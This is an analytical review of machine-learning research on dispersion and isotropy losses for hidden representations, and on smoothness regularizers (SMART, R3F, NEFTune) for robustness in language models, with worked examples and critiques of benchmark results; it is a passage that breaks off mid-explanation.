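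They say they use angles instead of cosines for numerical stability, but the choice also affects which pairs move. When two parallel vectors open to an angle of 1°, their cosine falls by only 0.00015, so a penalty on the cosine pushes very weakly on vectors that almost coincide, which is the case that condensation produces. A penalty on the angle pushes just as hard at 1° as at 90°. The gradient formula for the angle is undefined when the vectors are exactly parallel, so the code limits it near that point.

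The temperature τ determines how much more the closest pairs count than the others. Each pair's weight in the gradient is proportional to exp(−D/τ). With τ = 1, a pair pointing the same way has about 2.7 times the weight of a pair pointing opposite ways. With τ = 0.1, it has about 22,000 times the weight, so pairs that are already far apart have almost no effect on the gradient. With a very large τ, all pairs count equally and the loss behaves like an average of the angles.

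The exponential applies to each pair separately, so the shortcut with S no longer works and every pair has to be compared. The number of pairs grows with the square of the sequence length, from about 524,000 per layer for 1,024 tokens to about 8.4 million for 4,096. Liu and colleagues note that one can compare a sample of the tokens instead. In their experiments, the loss lengthened training by only 3% to 5%.

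### Four vectors on a compass

Four unit vectors are enough to show how the two losses differ. In one arrangement, two point east and two point west. In the other, one points in each direction: north, south, east and west.

Four vectors make six pairs. In the first arrangement, two pairs point the same way and have a cosine distance of 0, while the other four point opposite ways and have a distance of 2. The average distance is 4/3. In the second arrangement, four pairs are at right angles, with a distance of 1, and two are opposite, with a distance of 2. The average is again 4/3. The vectors sum to zero in both cases, so the push-away loss is at its minimum, even though the first arrangement has only two directions.

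To compare the dispersion loss in the two cases, it is convenient to replace the sum inside the logarithm with a mean. This only subtracts a constant, so it has no effect on training. With τ = 1, the losses are

two east, two west: log((2 × 1 + 4 × e^(−1))/6) ≈ −0.55

north, south, east, west: log((4 × e^(−1/2) + 2 × e^(−1))/6) ≈ −0.64

The loss is lower for the even spread because the exponential penalises a pair at 0° more than a pair at 180° can offset. Switching from cosines to angles cannot alone explain the difference, since the average angle is 120° in both arrangements.

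At this temperature, the loss is only slightly lower for evenly spread vectors than for opposite pairs. Four identical vectors would have a loss of 0. Splitting them into two opposite pairs lowers it by 0.55, and spreading them evenly lowers it by only another 0.09. With τ = 0.1, the difference would be far larger, with a loss of about −1.10 for the opposite pairs and −5.40 for the even spread.

### Training GPT-2 for 1,000 steps

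Li and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on Wikipedia text. For each of three learning rates, they used validation text to choose λ from eleven values between 0.001 and 0.5. The push-away loss lowered test perplexity at every learning rate.

| Learning rate | 500 steps, plain | 500 steps, push-away | 1,000 steps, plain | 1,000 steps, push-away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 226.1 | 217.5 | 111.3 | 108.2 |
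| 0.0007 | 195.0 | 193.8 | 96.7 | 93.6 |
| 0.0005 | 166.2 | 165.6 | 83.0 | 82.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the best runs with and without the added loss. The loss improves the score by 0.6 points at 500 steps and by 1.0 point, or about 1%, at 1,000 steps. Lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0005 gained 28 points without the added loss. The lowest learning rate tested was also the best, so an even lower one might have improved the baseline further. Li and colleagues do not report how much results vary between repeated runs, so it is hard to tell whether a one-point gain is more than chance.

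Training was also very short, at 1,000 steps of 32,768 tokens each, or about 33 million tokens in total, and perplexity was still halving between the two measurements. The results are consistent with the loss slightly speeding up early learning, but they don't show whether it would improve the finished model.

A second experiment mixed Wikipedia text with Python code and produced larger gains. The loss pushed apart only pairs of hidden states from different domains. After 1,000 steps, the best plain run had a perplexity of 166.9 on Wikipedia and 22.1 on code. The best results with the loss were 150.2 (10% lower) and 20.5 (7% lower), at different learning rates.

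It is unclear whether dispersion in general caused the improvement. The two-domain loss is lowest when all the Wikipedia states point one way and all the code states point the opposite way. If the east-pointing vectors in the example come from Wikipedia and the west-pointing ones from code, the average distance between domains is 2, the maximum. If Wikipedia has north and east while code has south and west, the average is only 1.5. The loss is therefore lower when the states within each domain are crowded together. It may have helped by training the model early on to distinguish prose from code, and a simpler signal, such as a domain-classification term, might have done the same.

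Li and colleagues then tested the opposite change by training the Wikipedia model with an extra loss that squeezed hidden states together, at λ = 0.1. After 1,000 steps at the best learning rate, perplexity was 101.7 instead of 83.0, and it increased even more at the other two learning rates. They interpret this as support for the view that dispersion drives good performance. The result is good evidence that a model needs some separation between its hidden states, since different predictions require different states. But squeezing raised perplexity by 18.7 points while spreading lowered it by only 1.0, so a model may need the spread it develops by itself and benefit little from more.

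### Further training of published models

Liu and colleagues tested their loss more broadly by training two pretrained GPT-2 models and two pretrained Qwen3 models, each on another 200 million tokens from WikiText-103, a stage they call mid-training. They repeated the training with three random seeds and averaged the scores on ten language-understanding benchmarks.

They also tested three other ways of spreading vectors. Decorrelation penalises correlations between the dimensions of the hidden states. The ℓ2-repel loss replaces the angle with the squared straight-line distance, and it needs a second penalty on length because vectors could otherwise move apart just by getting longer. Orthogonalisation pushes two vectors apart only until they are at right angles. For comparison, they used random noise, added to the embeddings during training, and active forgetting, which periodically resets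 the layer that turns tokens into vectors.

| Average score | GPT-2 | GPT-2 medium | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training | 34.35 | 37.80 | 44.11 | 53.18 |
| Prediction loss only | 34.95 | 38.55 | 45.93 | 54.57 |
| With noise | 35.15 | 38.16 | 46.17 | 53.78 |
| With active forgetting | 35.36 | 38.13 | 46.79 | 53.89 |
| With decorrelation | 35.41 | 38.81 | 46.62 | 55.01 |
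| With ℓ2-repel | 35.42 | 38.61 | 46.23 | 46.22 |
| With orthogonalisation | 35.42 | 38.74 | 46.80 | 55.04 |
| With dispersion loss | 35.61 | 39.35 | 47.45 | 55.68 |

The dispersion loss has the highest average score for all four models, between 0.66 and 1.52 points above ordinary training on the same text. This consistency is the best evidence that the loss is useful. In GPT-2, it also visibly spread out the hidden states, whereas ordinary training left them almost as condensed as before. But the gains are small compared with the effect of model size. Qwen3-0.6B rose from 45.93 to 47.45, while Qwen3-1.7B scored 53.18 before any extra training.

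Much of the improvement in Qwen3-0.6B also appears with methods that don't directly push hidden states apart. Active forgetting reached 46.79, which is more than half of the gain. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the dispersion loss raised the score from 29.5 to 37.5, and noise raised it to 35.0. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the score rose from 44.3 to 49.8 with the dispersion loss and 49.4 with noise. Some of the benefit may therefore come from any disturbance to training that keeps the model from fitting WikiText too closely. Disturbance can't be the whole explanation, though, because in the larger Qwen model and GPT-2 medium, noise and forgetting did worse than ordinary training while the dispersion loss still helped. Measuring how far each method spread the hidden states, and whether scores rose with the spread, would help to separate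 the effect of spreading from that of disturbance.

The variants also provide mixed evidence that more spread is better. Orthogonalisation and decorrelation both improved on ordinary training in all four models. The ℓ2-repel loss was unreliable, and Qwen3-1.7B's average fell by more than 8 points with it. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of balancing two aims, pushing vectors apart and limiting their length.

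They suggest that orthogonalisation falls short of the dispersion loss because it doesn't push vectors beyond 90°. But the vectors as a whole have very little room beyond 90°. The average cosine similarity of n unit vectors can't be lower than −1/(n − 1), which is about −0.001 for 1,024 tokens. Some pairs can be further apart, but only if others are closer together. A more likely reason is that the two losses push with different force on pairs below 90°.

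Liu and colleagues also varied the settings in GPT-2. Ordinary training scored 34.95, and the dispersion loss at λ = 0.1 and τ = 1 scored 35.61. Changing λ to 0.01, 0.5 or 1 gave scores of 35.36, 35.37 and 35.29, and changing τ to 0.1, 0.5 or 2 gave scores between 35.27 and 35.42. All seven settings beat ordinary training, so the loss does not need careful tuning. But the main result uses the setting that scored best of the seven on the same ten benchmarks, which may exaggerate the benefit. The other six settings average 35.34, which is no better than decorrelation or orthogonalisation. This selection problem is less serious for the Qwen models if, as Liu and colleagues indicate, they fixed the settings on GPT-2 first.

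The strength of the push, λ, also matters surprisingly little. The gain over ordinary training stayed between 0.3 and 0.7 points when λ increased a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1. If dispersion itself produced the gain, one might expect a stronger push to have a clearer effect, unless even the weakest push already spreads the vectors enough.

In another test on GPT-2, they applied the loss to either the earlier or the later half of the layers. It worked better in the later half, where condensation is worse, which fits their explanation. The differences were small, though. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, the model scored 33.3 with the loss in the later layers and 33.0 with it in the earlier ones. The average score with the loss in the later half was 35.37, below the 35.61 with it in all layers.

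### Training from scratch on 156 billion tokens

In the largest test of the dispersion loss, Liu and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-0.6B from scratch on 156 billion tokens of web text. The average score was 34.84 with the prediction loss alone and 36.01 with the dispersion loss added.

| Benchmark | Prediction loss only | With dispersion loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 37.8 | 45.2 | +7.4 |
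| PIQA | 64.5 | 68.5 | +4.0 |
| LAMBADA | 24.0 | 27.5 | +3.5 |
| MedMCQA | 26.5 | 29.5 | +3.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 22.0 | 24.5 | +2.5 |
| MMLU | 24.6 | 24.9 | +0.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 41.5 | 40.0 | −1.5 |
| ANLI | 34.0 | 32.0 | −2.0 |
| OpenbookQA | 15.5 | 13.5 | −2.0 |
| WinoGrande | 58.0 | 54.5 | −3.5 |

Six of the ten benchmark scores rise by a total of 20.7 points and four fall by a total of 9.0, for a net gain of 11.7. TruthfulQA rises by 7.4 points, and the other nine benchmarks gain about half a point on average.

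TruthfulQA is an awkward benchmark to rely on because a model can do badly on it by learning common misconceptions well. In Liu and colleagues' table, the score falls with size in the GPT-2 family, from 40.3 in the smallest model to 38.0 in the largest. It mostly rises with size in Qwen3 models. A higher score from a weak model may therefore mean that it has learned more about what is true, or only that it is less likely to repeat what people often say.

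Liu and colleagues don't report how much the scores in this experiment vary across random seeds. Except on TruthfulQA and MMLU, every score is a multiple of 0.5, which would be consistent with 200 questions per benchmark. If so, the sampling error on a score near 50% would be about 3.5 points, and most of the changes in the table could be due to the choice of questions. Comparing both models on the same questions reduces this error, but with only one run of each, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from their random starting points.

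The baseline was also weak. It scored 24.0 on LAMBADA, whereas the smallest GPT-2, with about a fifth as many parameters, scored 30.8 before any further training. The learning rate was 0.00005, a tenth of the lowest rate that Li and colleagues tried on that smaller model. A baseline trained with a better learning rate might leave less room for improvement, as happened in the GPT-2 experiments.

Two of the benchmarks on which scores fell have some connection with robustness. People wrote the examples in ANLI to fool a language model, which had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. There are three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33. Scores of 34.0 and 32.0 mean that neither model could do the task, so the drop doesn't show which one is harder to fool. WinoGrande, whose creators also filtered out easy questions, has two possible answers, and both models did better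 than chance. The drop from 58.0 to 54.5 would amount to seven questions out of 200.

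## When is it better to leave representations uneven?

Language models fine-tuned to classify text usually score slightly higher when their hidden states vary less evenly across directions. But vectors used to measure how similar texts are tend to work better when they vary more evenly. The small gains from dispersion losses are consistent with both findings, because these losses widen the angles between vectors, and vectors can have wide angles between them while still varying mostly in one direction.

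### Why cosine similarity does not measure isotropy

Whether a set of vectors is isotropic depends on its covariance matrix:

C = (1/n) Σ_i (x_i − μ)(x_i − μ)ᵀ

Here μ is the average of the n vectors. Each diagonal entry of C is the variance of one coordinate, and each off-diagonal entry measures how two coordinates vary together. The set is isotropic if C is a multiple of the identity matrix, with equal variances on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

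Four unit vectors pointing north, south, east and west have a variance of ½ along each axis and no covariance, so they are isotropic. Their average pairwise cosine similarity is −1/3. Adding 10 to the first coordinate of each gives (10, 1), (10, −1), (11, 0) and (9, 0). All four now point almost due east, and their average cosine similarity is 0.993. But the mean μ has moved by the same amount, so the differences x_i − μ and the covariance matrix C are unchanged, and the vectors are still isotropic.

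By contrast, if the original east and west vectors become three times as long, the variances become 4.5 east–west and 0.5 north–south, but no direction changes, so the average cosine similarity stays at −1/3. Li and colleagues' push-away loss therefore has the same value before and after the stretch.

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, tested their own measure and four others for six properties that a measure of isotropy should have. Average cosine similarity had only one of them, which is that it does not change when the vectors rotate. They also found that the coordinates of GPT-2's average vector on Wikipedia text range from −32 to 198, so real models have large shifts like the one in the example. Cosine similarity can also be near zero when the points are uneven. When Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding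 Space*, centred each cluster of GPT-2's hidden states on zero, random pairs of words had cosine similarities near zero even though the points still lay along a line.

### IsoScore*, step by step

IsoScore summarises the covariance matrix as a number between 0 and 1. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) adapts it into IsoScore*, which works as a training signal. For d-dimensional vectors, the calculation has five steps.

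1. Calculate the covariance matrix C_X of the vectors in the training batch.
2. Mix it with the covariance matrix C_S of a much larger sample: C = (1 − ζ)C_X + ζC_S. This is shrinkage, and ζ sets its strength.
3. Find the eigenvalues v_1, …, v_d of C, which are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. For the stretched vectors, they are 4.5 and 0.5.
4. Rescale the list of eigenvalues to length √d, the length of a list of d ones. The example becomes (1.41, 0.16). Then measure its distance from the list of ones and divide by the largest distance possible, √(2(d − √d)). The result, δ, is 0.86 in the example.
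5. Convert δ into a score: ((d − δ²(d − √d))² − d) / (d(d − 1)). The stretched vectors score 0.22.

Shrinkage is necessary because a small batch looks less isotropic than the distribution it comes from. A batch of 500 vectors can vary in at most 499 directions, so in 768 dimensions at least 269 eigenvalues of its covariance matrix are zero, no matter how even the full distribution is. Rudman and Eickhoff calculate C_S from 250,000 token vectors and update it after each pass through the training data.

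The last three steps simplify to

IsoScore* = (PR − 1)/(d − 1), where PR = (Σ v_k)² / Σ v_k²

The participation ratio (PR) is the effective number of dimensions along which the vectors vary. It is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and d if the variance is the same in every direction. The stretched vectors have a PR of 1.22.

### Fine-tuning with more or less isotropy

Rudman and Eickhoff add the score to the task loss, a method they call I-STAR:

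L = L_task + λ(1 − IsoScore*)

A positive λ makes the hidden states more isotropic and a negative λ makes them less so. The score covers the token vectors of all layers, pooled into one set.

They fine-tuned BERT and two smaller variants, ALBERT and DistilBERT, on nine tasks. The tasks cover sentiment (SST-2 and SST-5), whether one text supports or answers another (QNLI and RTE), paraphrase (MRPC and QQP), grammatical acceptability (CoLA), graded similarity (STS-B) and finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD). For comparison, they also applied the cosine penalty of Gao and colleagues to the last layer's hidden states, with λ = 1. Each cell of the table lists the mean scores over five random seeds for plain fine-tuning, I-STAR and the cosine penalty, in that order.

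| Task | ALBERT | BERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.08 / 93.08 / 91.86 | 92.40 / 92.65 / 92.01 | 91.36 / 91.42 / 90.94 |
| QNLI | 90.28 / 91.41 / 90.91 | 89.49 / 89.51 / 89.67 | 87.40 / 86.25 / 86.68 |
| RTE | 71.34 / 72.56 / 65.99 | 62.24 / 62.53 / 61.52 | 56.82 / 58.05 / 57.04 |
| MRPC | 86.96 / 87.84 / 86.91 | 86.51 / 86.76 / 85.29 | 83.68 / 84.17 / 83.58 |
| QQP | 89.98 / 89.97 / 89.81 | 90.44 / 90.36 / 90.45 | 89.57 / 89.67 / 89.55 |
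| CoLA | 54.56 / 55.22 / 49.59 | 59.22 / 59.60 / 57.90 | 50.16 / 50.03 / 49.30 |
| STS-B | 89.07 / 88.91 / 87.98 | 86.15 / 86.44 / 86.30 | 84.75 / 85.28 / 84.41 |
| SST-5 | 54.23 / 55.02 / 54.76 | 50.00 / 50.64 / 49.44 | 49.48 / 50.13 / 48.65 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 90.32 / 90.33 / 90.08 | 87.02 / 87.76 / 86.89 | 83.23 / 83.69 / 83.47 |

I-STAR beat plain fine-tuning in 21 of the 27 comparisons, tied in one and lost in five, with an average gain of about 0.35 points. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between seeds. For example, ALBERT gained 1.2 points on RTE, but its I-STAR scores had a standard deviation of 1.3. BERT's gain of 0.7 points on SQuAD is clearer, because the standard deviation was only 0.1.

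Rudman and Eickhoff searched 24 combinations of λ and ζ for each model and task. Plain fine-tuning has neither setting, so I-STAR had more chances to score well by luck. But luck can't explain why the best λ was negative in all 27 cases, when half the values they tried were positive.

Positive values of λ may have done worse partly because they required a bigger change. If these models are already highly anisotropic before fine-tuning, a negative λ changes little, whereas a positive one has to rearrange the hidden states within a few passes through a small dataset. Rudman and Eickhoff acknowledge that fine-tuning requires rapid adjustments and that applying the penalty throughout pretraining might give a different result. Even with a positive λ, the later layers stayed highly anisotropic because the penalty mainly affected the early ones. The experiments therefore provide little evidence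 about how a model with an isotropic last layer would perform.

The cosine penalty lowered the score in 20 of the 27 comparisons, by 0.7 points on average and by about 5 points for ALBERT on RTE and CoLA. The penalty mostly shifted the average vector, particularly in one coordinate, so these results are not evidence against isotropy. After fine-tuning on SST-2 with the penalty, the last layers of the three models had IsoScore* values between 0.004 and 0.007, which in 768 dimensions is a participation ratio of about 4 to 6.

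Apart from constants, this penalty is the same as the push-away loss that Li and colleagues used to slightly lower GPT-2's perplexity, but it was at least twice as strong here as in any of their runs. A term that helps a little early in language-model training can therefore hurt at a higher strength when the model is learning to classify.

Shrinkage mattered more than the choice between I-STAR and plain fine-tuning on RTE, the only task on which Rudman and Eickhoff tested removing it. Compared with the best value of the shrinkage parameter ζ, removing shrinkage lowered performance by 3.85% for ALBERT, 6.19% for BERT and 0.76% for DistilBERT. Without shrinkage, ALBERT and BERT did worse than with plain fine-tuning, which has no isotropy term.

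### Do clusters rule out isotropy?

Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, suggest why classification might favour uneven vectors. They measure clustering with the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to others with the same label against its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is highest when points with the same label are close together and points with different labels are far apart. They argue that maximising isotropy requires every pair of points to be far apart, so the two aims conflict whenever two points share a label.

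They then connect clusters to linear classifiers, which score a label by taking the dot product of a vector x and a label vector c:

x · c = ½(‖x‖² + ‖c‖² − ‖x − c‖²)

For fixed lengths, the score rises as x approaches c. At the ideal optimum, all vectors with the same label collapse to a single point. Mickus and Attieh conclude that a set of points cannot both be isotropic and have well-defined clusters.

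That conclusion is too strong. Four tight clusters of equal size at the corners of a square have an almost perfect silhouette score, and their covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity, so their IsoScore is 1. The derivation does not cover this case because it drops a denominator from the formula for isotropy, as Mickus and Attieh acknowledge in their limitations section. The denominator matters because isotropy does not change when every distance is doubled.

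A narrower version of the argument works when there are few labels and many dimensions. If the vectors for K labels collapse to K points, they vary in at most K − 1 directions. When K is no larger than d + 1, the IsoScore can't exceed

(K − 2)/(d − 1)

With two labels, the limit is zero. With the five labels of SST-5 and 768 dimensions, it is about 0.004. The conflict does not arise for the compass clusters, because they have four labels in only two dimensions. It does not arise for next-token prediction either, because a vocabulary usually has tens of thousands of tokens, far more than the number of dimensions. The conflict therefore applies to fine-tuning on a small set of labels but not necessarily to language modelling. Li and colleagues even found that passages leading to the same next word moved apart as a Llama model's loss fell.

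Mickus and Attieh tested their argument by training vectors directly, together with a linear classifier, for 1,000 steps. They used four datasets:

| Vectors | Task | Correlation of IsoScore with silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence vectors | Positive or negative film review | −0.808 |
| Pairs of sentence vectors | Whether one sentence follows from another | −0.878 |
| Word2Vec word vectors | Part of speech | −0.947 |
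| Word2Vec word vectors | Broad category of meaning | −0.978 |

In all four, clustering increased and isotropy fell. The same happened on eight tasks from the GLUE benchmark with three sets of sentence vectors. The size of the correlations is not very informative, because both scores changed steadily during training, but their direction matches the argument's prediction.

The set-up was also close to the ideal case, since each vector could move freely, with no network having to produce it from text, and there was no held-out data. Mickus and Attieh say that their proof concerns optima and does not cover deep classifiers with nonlinear layers or how trained models behave on new data. They add that enforcing isotropy could still be a reasonable regulariser, because it may stop representations from becoming tied to one set of labels.

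### Tasks that depend on fine distinctions

Clusters are a disadvantage when a task requires ranking. If a search system groups documents into tight clusters, those in the same cluster are about equally similar to a query, so the system can't easily rank them. In a multilingual model, a German sentence may sit closer to other German sentences than to its English translation. Mickus and Attieh cite Haemmerl and colleagues, who found that isotropic spaces do much better on cross-lingual tasks, and Jung and colleagues, who found that isotropy helps retrieval.

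Rajaee and Pilehvar tested graded similarity without retraining any language model. They grouped hidden states into clusters, centred each cluster on zero, and removed the few directions in which it varied most. On STS-B, the rank correlation between the resulting sentence similarities and human ratings rose from 24.8 to 62.3 for GPT-2, from 47.4 to 66.0 for BERT, and from 56.0 to 71.4 for RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT. A simpler method that treated all the vectors as one cluster achieved most of the gain, with scores of 55.7, 65.5 and 70.1.

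Centring changes cosine similarities without making vectors more isotropic, so isotropy can't explain all of the improvement. But removing the dominant directions does make the variance more even, which can help, as Rajaee and Pilehvar found with verbs. In BERT, tense took up so much of the variance that it obscured meaning. Two uses of a verb with the same meaning but different tenses were further apart on average (14.87) than two uses with different meanings but the same tense (14.24). After they removed the dominant directions, the uses with the same meaning were closer together (10.32) than those with the same tense (10.50).

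The clearest evidence that the best amount of isotropy depends on the task comes from comparing prompts within single models. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, studied models that turn a text into one vector and take a prompt describing what the vector is for. They ran the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts through each model with different prompts and calculated the IsoScore of the resulting vectors. In gte-Qwen2, it was 0.005 with classification prompts, 0.006 with clustering prompts, and about 0.08 with retrieval or similarity prompts. For this model's 3,584-dimensional vectors, that range corresponds to an increase in participation ratio from about 20 to 280.

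Removing most of the classification vectors' coordinates also had little effect on accuracy. With only the first two coordinates of its vectors, gte-Qwen2 scored 76.3, slightly higher than an older model, E5-large, scored with all 1,024. Retrieval scores fell more quickly as coordinates were removed. These are correlations in trained models, so they don't show that changing the isotropy would change the scores.

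### The case for an isotropic Gaussian

Rudman and Eickhoff knew which task their models had to learn, whereas Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, ask what vectors a model should produce when their future use is unknown. Their method trains image models to give similar vectors to different views of the same image. A second loss term, SIGReg, pushes the vectors towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-curve distribution with the same spread in every direction. It projects the vectors onto random directions and penalises differences between each projection and a standard bell curve.

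Part of the argument for even representations concerns linear probes trained with a penalty on large weights. Along a direction with variance v, such a probe recovers a fraction v/(v + ρ) of the target pattern, where ρ is the penalty divided by the number of examples. Suppose ρ is 0.2 and the vectors have a total variance of 2. If two directions have a variance of 1 each, the probe recovers 83% along either one. If the variances are 1.8 and 0.2, it recovers 90% along the first and 50% along the second. The uneven vectors are better for a task that depends on the first direction but much worse for one that depends on the second, so even vectors give a better result in the worst case.

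Balestriero and LeCun also prove that, without the penalty, a probe's weights vary least from one training set to another when the variances are equal. In the example, the total variance of the weights is proportional to the sum of 1/v over the directions, which is 2 for the even vectors and 5.6 for the uneven ones. This larger variance in the weights needn't make the predictions worse, because stretching a direction threefold makes the probe's fitted weight three times smaller and leaves its predictions unchanged. For two kinds of nonlinear probe, they prove that the isotropic Gaussian minimises a measure of error, given a fixed total variance and some smoothness assumptions.

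A Gaussian is also a stricter target than isotropy. The four compass clusters are perfectly isotropic but do not form a bell-shaped cloud. A model that fully met LeJEPA's Gaussian target therefore could not have tight, well-separated clusters.

*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) points out in reply that natural tasks have structure and need not resemble the worst case. It also reports that SIGReg does not achieve its aim. After 200 passes through a dataset of small images, the 64-dimensional vectors had a participation ratio of 40, equivalent to an IsoScore of about 0.62.

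Das and Chaudhari object mainly to one property of a Gaussian, that a vector's length is independent of its direction. Training the model to match different views of an image tends to give ambiguous images shorter vectors, which links length to direction. They replaced SIGReg with separate terms for length, direction and independence. On a dataset with 100 image classes, linear-probe accuracy was 78.9% with SIGReg, 80.0% with all three terms, and 81.0% without the independence term.

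These results do not favour uneven variance, despite the paper's title. The version without the independence term had a participation ratio of 49 to 53 on the small images, so it was more isotropic than LeJEPA by the covariance definition. The improvement came from relaxing the Gaussian requirement while making the variances more equal.

### How far do the results conflict?

The experiments changed different things at different stages of training.

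| Method | Models | Stage | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-STAR with negative λ | BERT and two variants | Fine-tuning | Less even variance, all layers pooled | Usually slightly better on the task trained for |
| Removing dominant directions | GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa | After training | Clusters centred, variance more even | Much better on similarity |
| LeJEPA and its successor | Image models | Pretraining | Output vectors pushed towards even variance | Better probes with the more even version |
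| Dispersion loss | GPT-2, Qwen3 | Pretraining or further training | Wider angles between tokens in each layer | Slightly better average on benchmarks |

Much of the disagreement comes from using "isotropy" in different senses. Dispersion losses and the cosine penalty act on angles, so their results are not evidence for or against even variance. The remaining experiments also cover very different ranges of IsoScore*, which was below 0.01 in the last layers of the BERT-style models fine-tuned with the cosine penalty and about 0.6 to 0.8 in the image models. It is quite possible that lowering IsoScore* helps a little at one end of the scale and raising it helps at the other.

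On STS-B, Rajaee and Pilehvar greatly improved similarity scores by making vectors more isotropic, while I-STAR slightly improved BERT and DistilBERT by making their vectors less isotropic. The results probably differ because the methods produce scores differently. Rajaee and Pilehvar computed similarity directly from the vectors, and cosine similarity gives a dominant direction its full weight even if it represents tense. Developers usually fine-tune BERT on this task by giving it both sentences at once and training a final layer to output a rating. That layer can learn to ignore a dominant direction, so uneven variance does less harm.

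One result fits this explanation less well. Rajaee and Pilehvar also trained small neural networks to classify text from BERT's hidden states, without changing BERT itself. Removing the dominant directions raised the average score over six tasks from 61.2 to 63.2, even though the networks could have learned to ignore those directions. More even inputs may have been easier to train on, since the networks also learned faster on the two tasks for which Rajaee and Pilehvar plotted progress. The result counts against a general rule that isotropy harms classification.

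### What this implies for probes

The cluster argument suggests that isotropy could affect what probes can detect in a model's hidden states. For example, fine-tuning on film reviews might pull the hidden states into a positive and a negative cluster. A probe for sentiment would then be very accurate. But if each cluster collapsed to a point, a probe for tense could predict tense only from sentiment, because the vectors would contain no other information.

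An invertible linear transformation that evens out the variances doesn't change what an unpenalised linear probe can read. Isotropy should therefore affect probes only if the training that changes it also adds or removes information, or if the probe has a weight penalty or too little data to learn the weights it needs.

All this remains an inference for language models. Rudman and Eickhoff say that isotropic representations are theoretically desirable for interpretability, but they measured only task performance. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would fine-tune the same model with positive and negative λ, then probe both versions for properties that the task doesn't require, such as tense in a sentiment classifier.

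## Which training terms make a model steadier under altered or hostile input?

Dispersion and isotropy terms shape where a model's hidden states lie. Other training terms target how much the output changes when the input does, which is closer to the usual meaning of robustness. Many of them aim for local smoothness, where a small change in the input vectors changes the output only a little. Smoothness terms have often raised accuracy on ordinary and slightly damaged text, but those gains are weak evidence of resistance to hostile prompts. Two newer kinds of training have made such prompts succeed much less often, though the stronger versions also make models refuse more harmless requests.

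### Searching for the worst small change

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa with this penalty:

R = (1/n) Σ_i max D(f(x̃_i), f(x_i)), with the maximum taken over all x̃_i such that ‖x̃_i − x_i‖ ≤ ε

Here x_i is the i-th training text after the model has turned its tokens into vectors, f(x_i) is the list of probabilities the model gives to the possible labels, and x̃_i is a nearby input. D measures how far apart two lists of probabilities P and Q are:

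D(P, Q) = Σ_k (p_k − q_k) log(p_k/q_k)

D is the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two lists of probabilities, and it is zero when they are identical. If a small shift in the input changes the probabilities from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), D is about 0.54. The penalty needs no correct labels, because it compares only the model's own outputs.

Finding the true maximum takes too much computation, so Jiang and colleagues approximate it. They add a tiny random shift to the input, move it one step in the direction that increases D fastest, and limit the resulting shift to 0.00001 in each coordinate. An ordinary training step then lowers the task loss and the penalty together. SMART also keeps the model's predictions close to those it made slightly earlier in training.

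On MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, SMART raised BERT's accuracy from 84.5 to 85.6 on the kinds of text it was trained on and from 84.4 to 86.0 on other kinds. The slightly larger gain on other kinds of text is modest evidence of robustness to a new domain. Without the smoothness penalty, accuracy on the familiar kinds fell to 84.8, so the penalty seems to account for most of the gain. On RTE, a much smaller dataset for a similar task, BERT scored 63.5 with plain fine-tuning, 71.2 with SMART, and 70.8 with SMART minus the penalty, so the penalty made little difference there.

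Jiang and colleagues also tested robustness on ANLI, whose questions people wrote to fool earlier models. These questions differ greatly from the tiny shifts used in SMART training. RoBERTa trained with SMART on ANLI and three related datasets reached 57.1% test accuracy, against 53.7% for a published RoBERTa baseline. With ANLI alone, the figures were 56.9% and 51.9%. However, both models had trained on other ANLI questions, nobody wrote new questions to fool the SMART model, and the baseline figures came from a different paper. On the first of ANLI's three rounds, the SMART model trained on all four datasets scored 72.4%, below the baseline's 73.8%.

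### Random noise instead of a search

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, dropped the search. Their method, R3F, adds random noise z to the input vectors and penalises the resulting change:

R = D(f(x), f(x + z))

R3F takes about a third more compute than ordinary fine-tuning, whereas SMART at least doubles the compute. On MNLI, R3F's best run with RoBERTa scored 91.1, the same as SMART's published result.

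The gap between the effects of random noise and a worst-case shift grows with the number of dimensions. Suppose a score changes linearly with the input, with gradient g. A shift of length r in the direction of g changes the score by r‖g‖, while a random shift of the same length in d dimensions typically changes it by only about r‖g‖/√d. For a single token vector in RoBERTa-large, which has 1,024 dimensions, the random shift's effect is about 32 times smaller. R3F penalises the average change under random noise, so one steep direction among a thousand flat ones adds little to the penalty, even though an attacker would look for that direction.

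Aghajanyan and colleagues mainly wanted to stop fine-tuning from degrading what a model had already learned. In one test, they fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual model, and measured its accuracy in 15 languages without training it on each one. With R3F, average accuracy rose from 80.9 to 81.2, though in Swahili it fell from 73.9 to 72.6. A later paper on fine-tuning, *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022), used R3F rather than SMART as its baseline, on the grounds that R3F had already outperformed SMART.

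Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, simplified the idea again. They add noise to the token vectors while fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, but they don't compare the noisy output with the clean one. The model simply learns to produce the usual answer from a noisy input. For a text of L tokens with d-dimensional vectors, the noise is

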